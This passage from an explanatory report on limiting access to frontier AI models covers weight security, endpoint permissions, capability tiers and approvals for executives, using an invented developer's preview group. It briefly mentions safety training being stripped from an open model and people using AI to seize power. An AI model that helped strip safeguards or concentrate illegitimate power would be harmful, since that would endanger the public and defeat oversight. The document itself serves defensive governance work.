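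The Code treats access partly as a safety measure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists staged access among the ways a company can reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level. For example, a company could give a model to vetted testers before releasing it to the public. The Code also requires adequate cybersecurity throughout a model's life to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

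Each company sets a Security Goal, and the security measures it needs depend on that goal. ALLAI mentions blocking unauthorised network access, protecting the weights of unreleased models and guarding against insiders. The European Commission says companies will often need at least state-of-the-art measures, unless less advanced ones can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

A duty to prevent unauthorised access doesn't limit how many people a company can authorise. Luc is authorised to use Model 6 because the developer put him on the shared group's list. A thief using his account would be unauthorised, so the company must guard against that, but it could do so by improving sign-in security while keeping all 400 people on the list. The duty to address insider threats gives regulators a better argument for a shorter list. They could ask why a French-language reviewer needs a model without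 its filters, and the company would struggle to answer.

The Code also exempts a model from its security commitment if someone has released the weights of a more capable one. This makes sense when the main danger is what a thief could do with the model, since the thief could download a better one for free. It makes less sense for a small model trained on private company data, as some of xAI's may have been.

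### Why weights get more attention than endpoints

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, shaped much of the later discussion. It defined five security levels according to the attackers that a developer could expect to stop:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
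| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels gave developers and governments a common way to discuss how secure a company should be. The EU's Security Goal similarly requires a company to decide what it is defending against before choosing its defences. RAND's recommendations include keeping weights on a few well-guarded systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them.

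A developer could follow that advice and still have a shared preview group. Luc can send questions to Model 6 without getting a copy of its weights, so he wouldn't count among the people with access to them. A careful developer should move staff from weights to endpoints, but more of the remaining risk then comes from endpoint accounts.

Regulation has a similar gap. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that existing rules based on computing power cover training a model but impose no duties on running it. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Some researchers want cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent computers for training. Ansari points out that nobody has worked out how to apply such checks to the huge numbers of small, often automated requests that models receive.

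Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of running models and found commercial technology already in production for 15 of them, so technology is not the main obstacle. He rated them on the assumption that the company cooperates and its users lack exceptional skills, and none of the 20 would be adequate against a company backed by a capable state. The ratings are also mostly one researcher's judgements, although a second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also finds a gap in the law, but it concerns how governments can oversee AI companies and doesn't mean that companies lack tools for controlling their own staff.

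Security guidance focuses on protecting model weights because a developer can't undo their theft. But outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview through an endpoint, so endpoint access deserves more detailed guidance than it gets, even if protecting weights should remain the higher priority.

### A separate endpoint for dangerous capabilities

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, recommends limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses, along with training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use them. In its design, vetted users reach a model with a dangerous capability through a separate endpoint, and everyone else gets a version without that capability. The paper acknowledges that access control for AI is an emerging practice.

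How well this works depends on how the developer makes the ordinary version. A thief who steals that version's weights gets the capability if the two versions differ only in their safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do, but not if the developer has removed the capability itself. Removing a capability thoroughly is difficult, however, and may damage related skills that ordinary users need.

The design also depends on whom the developer counts as vetted. If the hypothetical developer gives Model 6 its own endpoint but lets all 400 group members use it, the separate endpoint doesn't narrow access. The endpoint needs its own list of 25 people.

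*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* offers a way to keep such a list from growing unnoticed. It recommends that developers make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for Model 6 might rely on 25 trained testers and a closed network. If someone proposed adding the model to the shared group, that argument would no longer hold, and the developer would have to explain why the model was still safe with 400 users. Red teamers, who look for weaknesses by behaving like attackers, could check the case by trying to reach Model 6 from Luc's account.

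### Tiers based on capability

A newer proposal would have regulators decide how widely each AI system should be available. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, divide systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Broad, including anonymous use |
| 2 | Research and development | Identified users, with controls that tighten as capability rises |
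| 3 | Frontier work | Vetted organisations and purposes, with full logging |

They rate each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier that any of these ratings indicates:

```
T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)
```

A system with moderate capability (T_C = 2) that can act for long periods without supervision (T_A = 3) would therefore be in Tier 3. Toh and Jain also set a limit on how widely a system may be available:

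```
X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)
```

*X* runs from 0 (no access) to 1 (anyone can download the system anonymously). The limit *B* decreases with capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*) and possible consequences (*D*), and increases with the developer's demonstrated safety (*S*).

These rules would keep the public away from a dangerous model, but they do little to stop approved users in the top tier from having access to more models than they need. Suppose the invented developer's six models are all in Tier 3. Luc's employer is a vetted organisation, model evaluation is an approved purpose, Luc has identified himself, and the system logs his requests. He appears to meet every condition, so he could use all six models, just as he can under the shared group.

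The tiers help more if they divide the preview models. Suppose three models are in Tier 2 and open to all 400 members, while the other three, including Model 6, are in Tier 3 and open to 150. At the assumed 0.5% theft rate, expected exposures fall from 12 to 8.25 a year, and the chance of a break-in to Model 6 falls from 86.5% to about 53%. Permissions for each model would reduce these figures further, to 3 exposures a year and an 11.8% chance.

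Toh and Jain want access to Tier 3 to depend on legitimate need, and they give systems with unproven or removable safeguards the narrowest access their tier allows. A strict regulator could use this to demand a short access list for Model 6. But *X* has no stated unit, so the regulator couldn't use the formula to decide whether 400 people, 25 or some other number is acceptable. The simplest fix would be to require a named person and purpose for each model in Tier 3.

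Toh and Jain's evidence also mostly addresses a different problem, whether to publish a model's weights. They cite research in which a team removed the safety training from an openly available model for less than $200 of computing. This is a good reason not to publish the weights of a dangerous model, but it doesn't show how a developer should divide access among people it has already approved. They describe their proposal as a governance framework rather than a technical mechanism, so a developer would need its own permission system to implement it.

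### Limits on senior insiders

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar question the assumption, behind most access controls, that an organisation's leaders want the controls to work. They argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power by replacing the soldiers, officials and other staff whose cooperation it would otherwise need. The heads of an AI company would be in a good position to try, especially if they alone could use its strongest models.

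The three researchers recommend that rules against such misuse apply inside the developer as well as to customers, and that no small group have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. A senior title therefore shouldn't bring access to a model with reduced safeguards. To use Model 6, the invented developer's research director would have to name an evaluation and get approval, like Dana.

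Ordinary approval isn't enough when an executive requests access and the approver works for that executive. NIST's catalogue lets each organisation choose who approves what, and those choosing may be the executives the control should restrain. A board committee or outside auditor could give the second approval and keep a copy of the logs that executives can't change. This would be too slow for everyday requests, but a developer should rarely need to give its leaders a model without safeguards.

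Narrow access can make this problem worse. Cutting Model 6's access list from 400 people to 25 reduces the risk of theft, but if all 25 report to one executive, it also leaves fewer people who might notice and object to misuse. Toh and Jain accept a similar drawback, noting that restricting frontier models concentrates capability in fewer hands. The developer can keep the list short while drawing testers from several teams and including some outside evaluators. It can also let a much larger group see what the model is used for.

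There is no public case of an AI company's leaders using a restricted model to seize power, and the argument depends on future models being able to replace large numbers of people. The controls are still worthwhile because an outside approver and protected logs also help against a thief who takes over an executive's account.

### How much support each control has

The ratings in the table are judgements. "Strong" means established standards recommend the control and public AI cases support it. "Moderate" means the control has good support of one kind, and "weak" means it rests mainly on argument.

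| Control | Failure it addresses | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each model, based on need | One account opens many models | Strong: general standards, METR's stolen key and the xAI leaks |
| A new decision for each new model | Old approvals carry over to models nobody considered | Moderate: zero trust guidance and the Gemini key problem |
| Expiry and regular reviews | Access continues after the work ends | Strong: general standards and leaked keys that worked for months or years |
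| Two approvers for dangerous models | One dishonest or compromised administrator adds users | Moderate: general standards, but no public AI case that tests it |
| Separate identities for programs and agents | A stolen program key opens everything its owner can use | Moderate: general standards, with AI-specific advice still in draft |
| Separate endpoint for dangerous capabilities | Ordinary users reach them by mistake | Moderate: detailed research design, but little published testing |
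| Capability tiers | The general public gets a dangerous model | Weak for access within the top tier, which the proposal barely addresses |
| Outside approval and protected logs for executives | Leaders misuse a model or hide its use | Weak: plausible argument, but no known case |
| Fewer people and systems with access to weights | Someone copies the model permanently | Moderate: wide expert agreement, but no confirmed public theft as of December 2025 |
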